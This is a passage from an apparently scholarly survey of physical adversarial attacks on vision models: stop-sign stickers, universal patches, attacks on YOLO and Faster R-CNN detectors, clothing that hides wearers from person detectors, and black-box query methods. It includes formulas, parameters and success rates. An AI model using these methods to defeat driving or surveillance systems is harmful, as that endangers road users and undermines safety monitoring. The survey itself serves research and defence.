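All five failures of the graffiti stickers happened at 10 feet or closer, and the stickers worked in all seven photographs taken from 15 feet or farther. The art stickers worked against GTSRB-CNN from every head-on position and failed only at an angle. In the drive-by tests, both classifiers recognised the stop sign despite the art stickers in frames taken within about 5 feet of it. Evtimov and colleagues observe that a car would recognise the sign too late at that distance.

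The success rates do not reflect how confident the classifiers were in the wrong labels. LISA-CNN recognised the clean stop sign with an average confidence of 96.8%. With the art stickers, its average confidence in "Speed Limit 45" was 62.4%, and in one photograph it gave that label only 37%, against 31% for "Stop". On the right-turn sign, its confidence in the target label never exceeded 52%, and in one case the label ranked first with 13%. A car that ignored any sign read with less than 90% confidence would have acted on none of the LISA-CNN sticker photographs, but it would also have ignored the stop sign. This threshold would have been much less effective against the attack on GTSRB-CNN, because that classifier gave the target label more than 90% confidence in eight of the 12 photographs where the attack succeeded.

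### How much weight the figures can bear

Each stationary result comes from 15 photographs of one sign. An attack that worked from 82% of all possible positions would succeed in all 15 photographs about one time in 20. For the graffiti stickers, 10 successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 85%. These estimates assume the positions were a random sample, but the researchers chose them deliberately, and a third were only 5 feet from the sign. The drive-by tests have more images, but neighbouring frames of a video look nearly the same, so 33 frames from two drives provide much less evidence than 33 separate trials.

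The test conditions were also mild. Lighting varied from indoor light to daylight without systematic control, and nothing blocked the view of the sign. The stationary test covered distances only up to 40 feet, although the researchers estimated that a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 45 feet to stop. The drive-by videos began farther away, but the car never exceeded 20 mph.

The researchers also trained both classifiers themselves, because they knew of no public classifier for US road signs. Neither model came from a car. LISA-CNN is very small even for its time, with about 717,000 weights in its three convolutional layers, against roughly 24 million in Inception v3. Its training set had 4,083 images, of which only 114 showed the 45 mph sign that served as the target. GTSRB-CNN used a published design known to do well on road signs, and the attack worked there too, so LISA-CNN's weakness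 cannot fully explain the attack's success.

The most important limitation is that the researchers cropped each sign by hand before classifying the photograph, so that it matched the pictures used in the optimisation. Once a tight crop has been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, a sign 40 feet away fills the image just as a sign 5 feet away does. Much of the attack's apparent robustness to distance comes from this step. When Eykholt and colleagues used looser, partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the art stickers produced the target label in 70% of images on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still misclassified 90% and 100% of the images respectively, so the looser crops mainly reduced the attacker's control over which mistake the classifier made. A car has to find the sign before it can crop it, and the next section discusses the objection that hand-cropping leaves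 out this harder problem.

*REAP* (Hingun, 2023), a later benchmark, tests patch attacks on more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs. It digitally applies a patch to each sign, matching the geometry and lighting of the original scene. The results suggest that patch attacks may be less of a threat than earlier work implied, and that success in simpler simulations does not predict success under realistic conditions. The benchmark does not repeat the RP2 experiment, but it is a good reason not to generalise from tests on one stop sign in a car park.

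### A microwave and a coffee mug

In the revised paper, Eykholt and colleagues also partly answered the objection about small classifiers by attacking Inception v3, which they had not trained, with stickers on a microwave and a coffee mug. They chose stickers because a full printed cover on a household object would look suspicious. They photographed these objects from closer than the road signs because the objects are smaller.

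The stickers made Inception v3 classify the microwave as a phone in 90% of the photographs of it. In photographs of the mug, the model chose cash machine 71.4% of the time and never mug. RP2 therefore does not depend on 32-pixel images or a choice between only 17 labels. But the test used one microwave and one mug, so the two rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on other objects. The mug's curved sides may have contributed to its lower rate, because a sticker on them appears to change shape as the camera moves.

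### A patch for any scene

RP2 produces stickers for one particular object. The attacker has to choose the sign in advance, photograph it and put the stickers in the right places. Brown, Mané and colleagues removed these requirements in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They computed a round, brightly coloured sticker that makes a classifier label a picture "toaster" wherever the sticker lies in the picture and whatever else the picture shows. In their best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. After they put the printed sticker beside the banana, VGG16 classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence.

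The patch $\hat{p}$ is the solution to

$$\hat{p} = \underset{p}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T,\; l \sim L}\Big[\log \Pr\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the target label. The operator $A$ takes the patch, turns and resizes it according to $t$, and puts it at location $l$ in the photograph $x$. This is EOT with one important addition: the average runs over many unrelated photographs as well as over rotations, sizes and positions, which favours features that work in front of any background.

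A patch also combines with the picture differently from an RP2 perturbation. RP2 adds its changes to the colours of the sign. The operator $A$ replaces what is underneath:

$$A(p, x, l, t) = m' \cdot p' + (1 - m') \cdot x$$

Here $p'$ is the patch after it has been moved, turned and resized, and $m'$ is its mask after the same changes. The result contains only the patch where the mask is 1 and only the photograph where it is 0, as with a real opaque sticker.

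The objective does not penalize size or visibility. In the workshop version of the paper, Brown and colleagues contrast this with ordinary EOT, which keeps the altered image close to the original. They argue that an attacker may not need to be subtle, since many systems run without a person checking each image, and a person who does see the sticker may mistake it for art.

Making an adversarial patch takes little computation. At each step, the code that Brown and colleagues released places the patch at a random position on a batch of photographs, rotated by up to 22.5 degrees either way and with a diameter between 10% and 100% of the image's width. It then adjusts the patch using the average gradient. A patch for one classifier took 500 steps, and a patch for five classifiers at once took 1,000 steps and 63 minutes.

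### Success by patch size

Brown and colleagues tested their patches digitally on five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. For every patch size, they inserted the patch at random places in 400 test images and counted how often the classifier answered "toaster". They computed some patches for a single model and one for all five together. Both are white-box attacks, because the models in the test are the ones that supplied the gradients. (A later section covers patches on models that did not.)

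They published these results only as curves. In *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, Hayes (2018) put the success rate at over 90% for a patch covering 10% of the image, then repeated the experiment and reported exact figures. The table gives Hayes's results for white-box toaster patches on three classifiers, with a confidence threshold of 0.90 for the target label. The second column gives the diameter of a round patch of that area in a square image.

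| Share of image area | Diameter, as share of image width | VGG-19 | ResNet-101 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 55% | 30% | 20% |
| 5% | 25% | 68% | 56% | 68% |
| 10% | 36% | 91% | 88% | 80% |
| 25% | 56% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A patch that covers 10% of the image is more than a third as wide as the picture. An attacker can easily arrange that on a table beside a banana, but a sticker on a street would have to be very large or very close to the camera to fill as much of the frame.

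With a stricter threshold of 0.99, the patches covering 2% of the image succeeded only 10% to 21% of the time. But for Inception v3, with patches covering 10% of the image, the stricter threshold gave a higher success rate, 87% instead of 80%. This difference exceeds the margin of error of about four points for a test on 400 images, so patch quality probably varies between optimisation runs. Patches targeting a golf ball instead of a toaster did about as well at 10% of the image, succeeding 84% to 93% of the time.

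A universal patch, which has to work in any scene, succeeds less often than one made for a single scene, especially when the patch is small. Hayes also tested patches computed for one photograph and one fixed position. When they covered 2% of the image, at the same threshold of 0.90, these patches produced their target label in 71% of cases on VGG-19, 68% on ResNet-101 and 58% on Inception v3. The universal toaster patch succeeded in 55%, 30% and 20% of cases. The difference disappeared by the time the patches covered 25% of the image. An attacker who knows exactly what the camera will see can therefore use a much smaller sticker.

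### Why a sticker can outweigh a banana

Brown and colleagues attribute the patch's effectiveness to how classifiers are trained. An ImageNet photograph may show several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the model has to learn which object stands out most. The patch exploits this by standing out more than any real object does.

Their control experiment supports this. An ordinary picture of a toaster worked far less well than patches of the same size. The code of Brown and colleagues records a small trial of each, with both inserts half as wide as the image. Xception classified 15 of 16 pictures with a patch as toasters, while Inception v3 classified one of 16 pictures with the ordinary toaster as a toaster. The two trials used different models, so they only illustrate the gap. Hayes found further evidence in maps of the pixels that influence the classifier's answer. These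 pixels are scattered in ordinary photographs but cluster densely around the patch in photographs that contain one.

The patch in the demonstration looks vaguely like a toaster. To disguise it, Brown and colleagues added a penalty for departing from a tie-dye pattern and cut the result into the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patches kept much of their effect but needed to be larger. As with the graffiti on the stop sign, making the design look more natural to people restricted the attack.

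There is less physical evidence for the patch than for RP2. Brown and colleagues printed it on a standard colour printer, without correcting for printable colours, and showed in a photograph and a video that it worked in several real scenes. They advised readers trying it to keep the sticker within 20 degrees of upright. They did not measure a success rate for the printed version, and the success rates for different patch sizes all come from patches inserted into image files.

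The salience explanation also implies a limit to the attack. A classifier must choose one label for the whole picture, so the sticker's label can replace the banana's. An object detector labels each object separately, so Brown and colleagues expected it to report a toaster at the sticker's location and still find everything else in the scene.

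## From sign classifiers to object detectors

A car's camera records a whole street rather than a cropped sign, so driving systems need an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. In 2017, researchers at the University of Illinois argued that the posters and stickers from the road-sign experiments would not fool a detector, and their tests supported this. Within a year, other groups had computed new patterns using the detectors themselves, and these patterns made the detectors miss stop signs in most frames of a video.

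### 1,805 boxes instead of one label

A classifier such as LISA-CNN returns one probability for each of its 17 labels. YOLO v2, a leading real-time detector of 2017, divides the picture into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. For each box, it returns 85 numbers: four for the box's position and size, one for the model's confidence that the box contains any object, and one probability for each of its 80 labels.

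Most of these boxes contain nothing of interest. The program multiplies each box's confidence by the probability of its most likely label, and discards the box if the product is below a threshold such as 0.1. A box with a confidence of 0.6 and a stop-sign probability of 0.5 scores 0.3, so it is kept. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same object, so a final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest confidence in each overlapping group and deletes the others.

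Objects are hard to hide from a detector. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) points out that hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes usually overlap an object, and that if an attack suppresses one, the detector keeps another. The attacker therefore has to suppress every box that could detect the object. Suppose 20 boxes could each detect a sign, and a pattern suppresses any one of them 95% of the time. If the boxes failed independently, the pattern would suppress all 20 only 36% of the time. This overstates the difficulty, because real boxes over the same sign share many pixels and tend to fail together.

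The pattern must also work at many positions and sizes. As a car approaches a sign, the sign moves from one grid cell of the image to another and grows from a few pixels to a large part of the frame.

Faster R-CNN, the other detector in most of the early experiments, works in two stages. The first stage is a network that proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second classifies each region and refines its box. To hide a sign, the attacker must make the detector misclassify every region that covers it.

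### The objection from distance

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, doubted that any existing attack could keep fooling a detector as a car approached a sign. They reasoned that a perturbation depends on a particular pattern of pixels, which changes with the camera's distance. A perturbed sign would therefore fool a detector only within a certain range, and a car that took a majority vote over many frames would still recognise the sign in time.

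To test this, they photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the pictures to the sign and perturbed them using gradients from YOLO. They used the fast method, the basic iterative method and L-BFGS, a version of Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest perturbation. For the fast method they allowed a change of 51 out of 255 per colour value, more than three times the largest limit in the 2016 experiment with printed photographs. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the printed signs were so small, these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign.

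| Perturbation | Detected at 0.5 m | Relative to clean signs | Detected at 1.5 m | Relative to clean signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Fast | 57% | 88% | 29% | 104% |
| Basic iterative | 29% | 45% | 27% | 96% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 52% | 33% | 118% |

At 0.5 metres, the iterative attack more than halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, it made almost no difference.

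The low detection rates for clean signs make this harder to interpret. YOLO missed 35% of the clean printouts at 0.5 metres and 72% at 1.5 metres, so the comparison at 1.5 metres depends on only 28 detected signs, probably the easiest ones. Still, the attack could have lowered the detection rate at that distance from 28% to zero, and it did not. The destruction rates, which appear to count only signs whose clean printout YOLO detected at the same distance, support the same conclusion. YOLO also detected the perturbed version of 32% of these signs at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres.

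Lu and colleagues also tested an attack that worked better from farther away. They computed perturbations for 30 signs on a sign classifier and showed the printouts to YOLO. With the fast method, YOLO's detection rate relative to clean signs was 70% at 0.5 metres and 23% at 1.5 metres. They attributed this to the coarser patterns produced by the classifier's gradients. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a pattern's working range depends on its coarseness, which an attacker can control.

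They also attached larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running in the car. YOLO rarely misread the perturbed signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others.

### The objection from cropping

Three months later, the same four researchers ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Evtimov and colleagues' original photographs and videos (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). The posters and stickers in that footage had fooled sign classifiers from many positions. Both detectors found the altered sign in every photograph in the earlier paper. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues published no frame counts because they considered the effect too strong to need significance tests.

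They observed that no practical system classifies closely cropped pictures of road signs, so an attack on a sign classifier matters only if it also works on a detector. They gave four reasons why it might not.

Cropping by hand, as the previous section explained, hides most of the effect of distance and angle.

The sign classifiers also took images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while a single grid cell in the first version of YOLO covered 64 by 64, so an attacker might have to influence four times as many pixels. This argument is weaker for YOLO v2, whose cells are 32 pixels wide, although each prediction draws on pixels outside its cell too.

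Detectors place their boxes inaccurately. Benchmarks commonly accept a box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size can be shifted sideways by a third of its width and still meet this standard. The stage that assigns the label may therefore receive the pattern in many different positions, whereas a hand-made crop always puts it in the same place.

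Finally, a detector can use an object's surroundings. In the July experiment, YOLO found the stop sign in 30% of the clean full photographs but in only 11% of the tight crops. Cropping also changed how much of the picture the sign filled, so context may not explain the whole difference.

Lu and colleagues claimed that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, but not that detectors were immune. They said such an object would have to withstand changes in distance, angle, lighting and bounding-box position all at once.

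Their tests are good evidence about the patterns that existed in 2017 but weak evidence about what was possible, because neither test combined a detector's own gradients with optimisation over many views. Evtimov and colleagues had computed their stickers from a small sign classifier, without gradients from YOLO or Faster R-CNN. In the July experiment, the researchers did use YOLO's gradients, but they computed each perturbation for a single picture instead of averaging over many distances and angles. Their loss was also inefficient because it pushed every number in YOLO's output towards zero, including the box coordinates, and they acknowledged that this may have weakened the attack.

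In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry's *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* described three adversarial stop-sign patterns, made by averaging gradients from Faster R-CNN over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. When the patterns were inserted into videos digitally, the detector found the sign in fewer than 10% of frames. Two of the patterns had little effect when printed. The detector found these signs in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for clean signs nearby. The third, much more extreme pattern lowered detection from 74% to 37%.

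Most of that third effect came from frames with trees behind the sign. The detector found the altered sign in 13 of 77 such frames and the clean sign in 71 of 77. With sky behind the sign, it found the altered one in 65 of 132 frames and the clean one in 80 of 128. The clean sign was 20 inches wide and the altered one 30, which if anything made the attack look weaker than it was. Patterns confined to a small area of the sign, as a sticker would be, worked only occasionally. Lu and colleagues concluded that fooling a detector was possible but took very large changes, and that the box-finding step acted as a natural defence.

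### Stickers computed on YOLO v2

The group behind the road-sign stickers replied the same month with a brief demonstration. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reported that YOLO v2 detected the group's newly stickered sign only when the camera was close. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) presented the full method, which adapted the group's sticker algorithm, RP2, in three ways.

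They first replaced the classifier's loss with the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in YOLO's output:

$$J_d(x, y) = \max_{s \in S^2,\; b \in B} P\big(s, b, y, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $s$ runs over the 361 grid cells, $b$ runs over the five boxes in each cell, and $P$ is the probability of the label $y$, a stop sign, in that box. If three boxes give the sign probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the optimisation first lowers the 0.8. Once that value falls below 0.6, the second box has the highest probability, and the optimisation lowers that one. When the maximum is below the detection threshold, the probabilities in all the boxes are below it too. Unlike the July loss of Lu and colleagues, this loss does not include box coordinates or other labels.

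The second change was to place the sign at a random position and angle in each round of the optimisation. Early versions of the pattern had failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture, but the new versions worked across many grid cells.

The third change dealt with distance. The original size penalty had produced speckled patterns that became less effective as the camera moved away. Eykholt and colleagues replaced it with total variation, the smoothness penalty from the eyeglass attack, which increased the range. The complete objective is

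$$\underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\;\; \lambda\, TV(M_x \cdot \delta) + NPS(M_x \cdot \delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\Big[J_d\big(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

with the mask $M_x$, the alignment function $T_i$ and the non-printability score as before. Nothing in it limits the size of the change any longer, only its roughness and its colours.

The researchers made a poster that covered the whole sign and two rectangular stickers for the top and bottom of a real stop sign. They filmed each for several seconds, starting 30 feet away and stopping when the sign left the frame. The table shows how often YOLO v2 failed to detect a stop sign.

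| Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 202 of 236 frames (85.6%) | 210 of 247 frames (85.0%) |
| Outdoors | 156 of 215 frames (72.5%) | 146 of 230 frames (63.5%) |

Eykholt and colleagues did not report how often YOLO v2 missed an unaltered sign under the same conditions, and Lu and colleagues had shown that the detector does miss clean signs. If YOLO v2 would have missed the sign in 20% of the outdoor frames anyway, the stickers would have hidden it in about 54% of the frames where the model would otherwise have detected it, not 63.5%. The true correction may be small, because a full-size sign within 30 feet is much easier to detect than a sheet of A4 paper, but it cannot be calculated from the published figures. The frames also come from only a few short videos.

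Even so, the result counters the majority-vote argument, because the detector missed the sign in most frames and not just in a narrow range. The stickers often failed once part of the sign had left the picture, possibly because one of the two rectangles was then out of view, but the poster did not have this weakness. The researchers also showed the same videos to Faster R-CNN, whose gradients they had not used, and the next section covers the results.

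They also made stickers that caused the detector to report stop signs where there were none. The optimisation first raised a box's confidence that it contained an object to 0.2, and then raised the probability that the object was a stop sign. The detector keeps a detection if the product of these two values exceeds 0.1, so a probability above 50% was enough. With several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The camera was never more than 10 feet away, and the results, which the researchers called preliminary, depended heavily on the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement.

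### Faster R-CNN, with a real sign alongside

*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN and tried to make the detector label a stop sign as a person or a sports ball. Its drive-by test included the control that was missing from the YOLO experiment.

They first had to get around a gap in the gradient. Faster R-CNN discards most of its proposed regions before classifying the rest, and backpropagation cannot pass through this selection. At each step, the program therefore ran the first stage normally, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and attacked the second stage's answer for all of them at once:

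$$\bar{L} = \frac{L(F(r_1), y') + \dots + L(F(r_m), y')}{m}$$

The attack minimised the average of $\bar{L}$ over many backgrounds and distortions, plus the penalty $c\,\|x' - x_o\|_2^2$.

Here $x'$ is the altered sign, $x_o$ the original and $y'$ the target label. The program transforms the altered sign by $t$ and pastes it onto a background $x$, and the $r_i$ are the $m$ regions that the detector keeps from the resulting picture. $F(r_i)$ is the model's prediction for one region and $L$ is its loss. The constant $c$ controls how closely the altered sign resembles a normal one. The attack could change only the red area, so that people could still read the white lettering.

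Chen and colleagues photographed the printed signs indoors, from the same 15 positions used in the road-sign experiments. The strongest "person" pattern produced its target label at 13 positions (87%), and at one more the detector found nothing. The "sports ball" pattern produced its target at only six (40%), though it prevented a correct detection at 14. Fainter versions did much worse. The detector still recognised the sign with the faint "person" pattern at 13 of the 15 positions.

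For the drive-by tests, they put a real stop sign beside the altered one and drove towards both from about 200 feet away, at 5 to 15 mph.

| Pattern | Frames | Altered sign read as a stop sign | Read as the target | Real sign detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | All |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 160 | All |
| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | – | All |

In nearly all the remaining frames, the detector found nothing at the altered sign's position. Comparison with the real sign rules out distance, light and the detector's ordinary errors as the main explanation. It does not completely rule out the paper, since Lu and colleagues had found that a detector recognised printed signs later than real ones even without a perturbation. But the detector usually recognised the faint "person" sign indoors at up to 40 feet, which suggests that printing a sign on paper was not enough to hide it.

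These patterns are obvious to anyone who looks at the sign, but Chen and colleagues expected that people would not mistake it for something else. The sports-ball design appears to have a ball painted in one corner. Chen and colleagues also noted that a real driving system would probably not use a general-purpose model that recognises sports balls.

### Hiding people

Unlike stop signs, which all look much alike, people differ in shape, clothing and posture, and a patch has no fixed place on them. To cope with this, the attack in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* optimises one patch over photographs of many pedestrians. YOLO v2 first finds the people, and the program then pastes the current patch onto the centre of each one, with random changes in size, angle, brightness and noise.

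The researchers compared three losses. The table shows the share of people that YOLO v2 still found, out of those it had found in the unaltered photographs.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87% |
| Lowers the "person" probability only | 78% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39% |
| Lowers the confidence that there is an object | 26% |

Lowering only the label's probability tends to make the detector label the person as something else. Another patch, which lowered the product of the label's probability and the object confidence, came to resemble a teddy bear, one of YOLO v2's other labels. Lowering the object confidence instead avoids this because the detector treats the box as empty. All these figures come from patches inserted into image files. The researchers also filmed people holding a printed patch, about 40 centimetres square, in front of their bodies.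 The patch generally worked when held in the right place, but the researchers gave no success rate.

Wu and colleagues supplied one. Instead of lowering only the highest score, their loss penalises every box whose score $\mathcal{S}_i$ is above −1:

$$L_{obj}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I} \sum_i \max\big\{\mathcal{S}_i(\mathcal{R}_\theta(I, P)) + 1,\; 0\big\}^2$$

The function $\mathcal{R}_\theta$ places the patch $P$ on every person in image $I$ with random distortions $\theta$. A positive score means a detection. A box that scores 0.5 adds 2.25 to the loss, a box at −0.5 adds 0.25, and a box at −1 or below adds nothing, so boxes already well below the threshold do not affect the optimization.

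In digital tests, the patch lowered YOLO v2's average precision for people from 63.6 to 10.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. A plain grey patch lowered it to 48.0, so covering part of the body accounts for only a minor part of the drop. Wu and colleagues then photographed people holding posters at 15 locations. The YOLO v2 patch worked poorly when held upside down, which is good evidence that the detector was responding to the specific pattern rather than to any busy design. Sweatshirts with these patterns hid the wearer from YOLO v2 in about half the photographs, but were much less effective against other detectors.

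Clothing adds the problem of folds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed someone walking in it and tracked how the corners of the squares moved. From these they computed how every other point on the cloth moved, using a thin plate spline:

$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U\big(\|\hat{p}_i - p\|_2\big), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

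The formula gives the horizontal or vertical shift of a point $p$ with coordinates $\phi$ and $\psi$. The first three terms move, stretch or slant the whole shirt, and the sum adds local bends around the $n$ tracked corners $\hat{p}_i$. Because the formula is differentiable, the attack could average over real folds just as EOT averages over camera angles. The table gives the share of video frames in which the printed shirts hid their wearers.

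| Design on the shirt | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 cardboard patch | 18% | 14% |
| New design, without the fold model | 37% | 26% |
| New design, with the fold model | 57% | 47% |

Xu and colleagues counted a person as detected only if the model's confidence was at least 0.7, which makes evading detection easier than a lower threshold would. The shirt worked best within 4 metres and within 20 degrees of head-on. At 30 degrees the success rate fell sharply because the body hid part of the pattern, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not record the pattern clearly. When the wearer sat down, the shirt hid them in 32% of frames.

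Wu and colleagues also tried thin plate splines, but these made the patches worse. They thought the extra distortion made the optimisation too difficult. The two groups may have got opposite results because Wu and colleagues simulated random crumpling, while Xu and colleagues used folds measured on a moving person.

A patch on the chest is hidden from the camera when the wearer turns around. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, therefore designed a pattern that covers the whole garment. They made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth, and the clothes fooled person detectors from several viewing angles.

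### Newer detectors

YOLO v2 and the original Faster R-CNN are now old, but researchers have continued to fool their successors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (August 2026) describes clothing with squares of aerogel, an insulating material, on the inside. The squares appear black to a thermal camera. With the squares in computed positions, the clothing hid its wearers from YOLOv9 in 80% of cases indoors and 77% outdoors. The paper also has one of the best controls. The same kind of squares in random positions hid wearers in 27% of cases indoors and 23% outdoors, so most of the effect came from the arrangement.

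Results for ordinary cameras vary widely between methods and detectors. *VFACamou* (2026) reports two sets of results for UV-Attack, an earlier method for designing adversarial clothing. In the better set, UV-Attack succeeded 58% of the time against YOLOv8 but only 22% against YOLOv9. The YOLOv9 figure probably measures transfer, so it is weak evidence of what an attacker with that model's gradients could do. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds a camouflage pattern from small tiles and optimises it over simulated views, lighting and backgrounds. It reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. It also tests the pattern on real clothing at different distances and angles.

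*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) also reports substantial, though weaker, effects on YOLOS, a newer detector that uses a transformer instead of the convolutional networks in older ones. However, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* that existing patches often have limited success in difficult real conditions. They attribute this to attacks that target only one part of the detector, and add two terms to the usual confidence loss. One pushes boxes away from the person, and the other is meant to make non-maximum suppression delete more of the confident boxes.

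Two recent road tests are closer to the situation Lu and colleagues had in mind, although both are small. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which researchers filmed a pedestrian from an approaching car. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet of paper, but missed them when they held an adversarial patch printed on a single A4 sheet.

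In the other test, reported in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers printed a stop sign with a pattern made using the ShapeShifter method and drove a test vehicle towards it from 50 metres away. The pattern fooled the vehicle's object detector at 25 and 20 metres. A second model in the vehicle, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign at both distances, because the researchers had optimised the pattern only against the detector.

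## Why these attacks need gradients, and what an attacker can do without them

Most of the attacks described so far used gradients from the same model that the researchers then tested. Convenience explains part of this. Kurakin and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the model mainly so that they could run every experiment on Inception v3, without having to train another classifier that performed as well. But there is also a computational argument for using gradients, which has four premises:

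- An attacker has to choose hundreds of thousands of colour values, and the possible combinations are far too numerous to search blindly.
- A physical attack has to work from many views, so the attacker has to test each candidate pattern many times.
- Printing a pattern and photographing it takes minutes, so the attacker can run only a few of these tests on real objects.
- Only the input gradient shows how to change every pixel value at once.

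The four premises have exceptions, and researchers have used several of them to build working physical attacks without a model's weights. If the premises always held, nobody could design such an attack in a reasonable time.

### The cost of one step without the weights

An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient in one backward pass. Without them, the most direct way to measure it is finite differences, which means changing one colour value at a time. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 values, so this takes 268,204 queries, including one for the unaltered image.

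Averaging over views multiplies the number of queries and backward passes needed. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 rendered views at each step of designing the turtle. An attacker without the weights could still use the rendering program to carry a gradient from each picture back to the texture, but would have to estimate the gradient at each picture from queries. Each step would then take 40 × 268,204, or about 10.7 million, queries instead of 40 backward passes.

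The table shows how long 10.7 million tests would take at three illustrative speeds.

| How the attacker tests each change | Assumed speed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Sending image files to the model | 100 per second | 30 hours |
| Projecting patterns onto the object | 1 per second | 124 days |
| Printing patterns | 1 per minute | 20 years |

This is the time for one step, and most of the attacks in earlier sections took hundreds or thousands of steps. With real objects, the measurements would also be unusable. Biton and colleagues found that photographs of an unchanging scene differ from one another, and this noise would swamp the effect of slightly changing one colour value.

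Finite differences need fewer queries when a mask limits the area being changed or when the input is small. The eyeglass frames covered about 3,300 pixels, so each step would take roughly 9,900 queries per photograph, or about 89 million for the whole attack with 30 photographs and 300 steps. The road-sign classifiers took images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 values. Averaging over the 34 photographs used for the poster attacks would take about 104,000 queries per step, while an attacker with the weights would need only 34 backward passes.

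### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Finite differences are wasteful because each query tests a single value. An attacker can instead change all the values at once in a random direction and see whether the loss rises or falls. Repeating this for $n$ directions gives an estimate of the gradient:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[J(X + \sigma u_i,\, y) - J(X - \sigma u_i,\, y)\big]\, u_i$$

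Here $u_i$ is a list of random numbers, one for each pixel value, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. The estimate shifts towards $u_i$ if the loss rises in that direction, and away from it if the loss falls.

With 50 directions, this takes 100 queries and gives a poor estimate of the gradient. A small step along the estimated gradient typically raises the loss only about $\sqrt{50/268{,}203}$, or 1.4%, as much as an equally long step along the exact gradient. But finite differences need about 2,700 times as many queries to make about 73 times as much progress, so the rough estimate makes about 37 times as much progress per query.

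Ilyas and colleagues used this kind of estimate in their targeted attacks on Inception v3. A complete attack took a median of 11,550 queries, less than a twentieth of what finite differences need for a single step. An attacker can therefore succeed by taking many steps in directions that are only slightly better than chance, without knowing the effect of every pixel.

With random directions, the attacker also needs fewer queries to cover many views. The attacker can draw a new view for each pair of queries instead of repeating every measurement on all 40 views, so the estimate averages over directions and views together. This makes the estimate noisier, and the attack will need more steps.

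Access is a harder problem, because the attacker has to submit thousands of images and read the model's scores for each one. Some online services allow this, but a car's camera does not accept image files, and its dashboard may display a recognised speed limit without the probabilities behind it. When Ilyas and colleagues could see only the top label, they needed more than 200 times as many queries as when they could see the scores.

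### Moving an ordinary sticker

An attacker can also search among far fewer possibilities. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) used ordinary stickers and searched over only two parameters, the stickers' position on the face and their angle. The attacker does not print a computed pattern, so inaccurate colours matter much less. Gradients would have been of little use anyway, because the stickers must not cover the eyes or mouth, which leaves gaps in the allowed positions, and the model's score can jump from one position to the next.

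The search starts with 120 random placements and uses the model's scores to rank them. It then generates new candidates, some by combining existing placements and others by shifting the best ones slightly in each of eight directions. It keeps the better candidates and repeats the process for up to 30 rounds. The small shifts help because successful placements tend to lie close together. When Wei and colleagues tried every position on 2,000 faces, they found clusters of successful placements on more than 96% of the faces that the sticker could disguise at all.

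The table shows how often one sticker stopped each of three face recognition models from identifying the person, in tests on image files. For the last two columns, the researchers went through every allowed position at 30 angles until one worked.

| Model | Success, guided search | Queries | Success, exhaustive search | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
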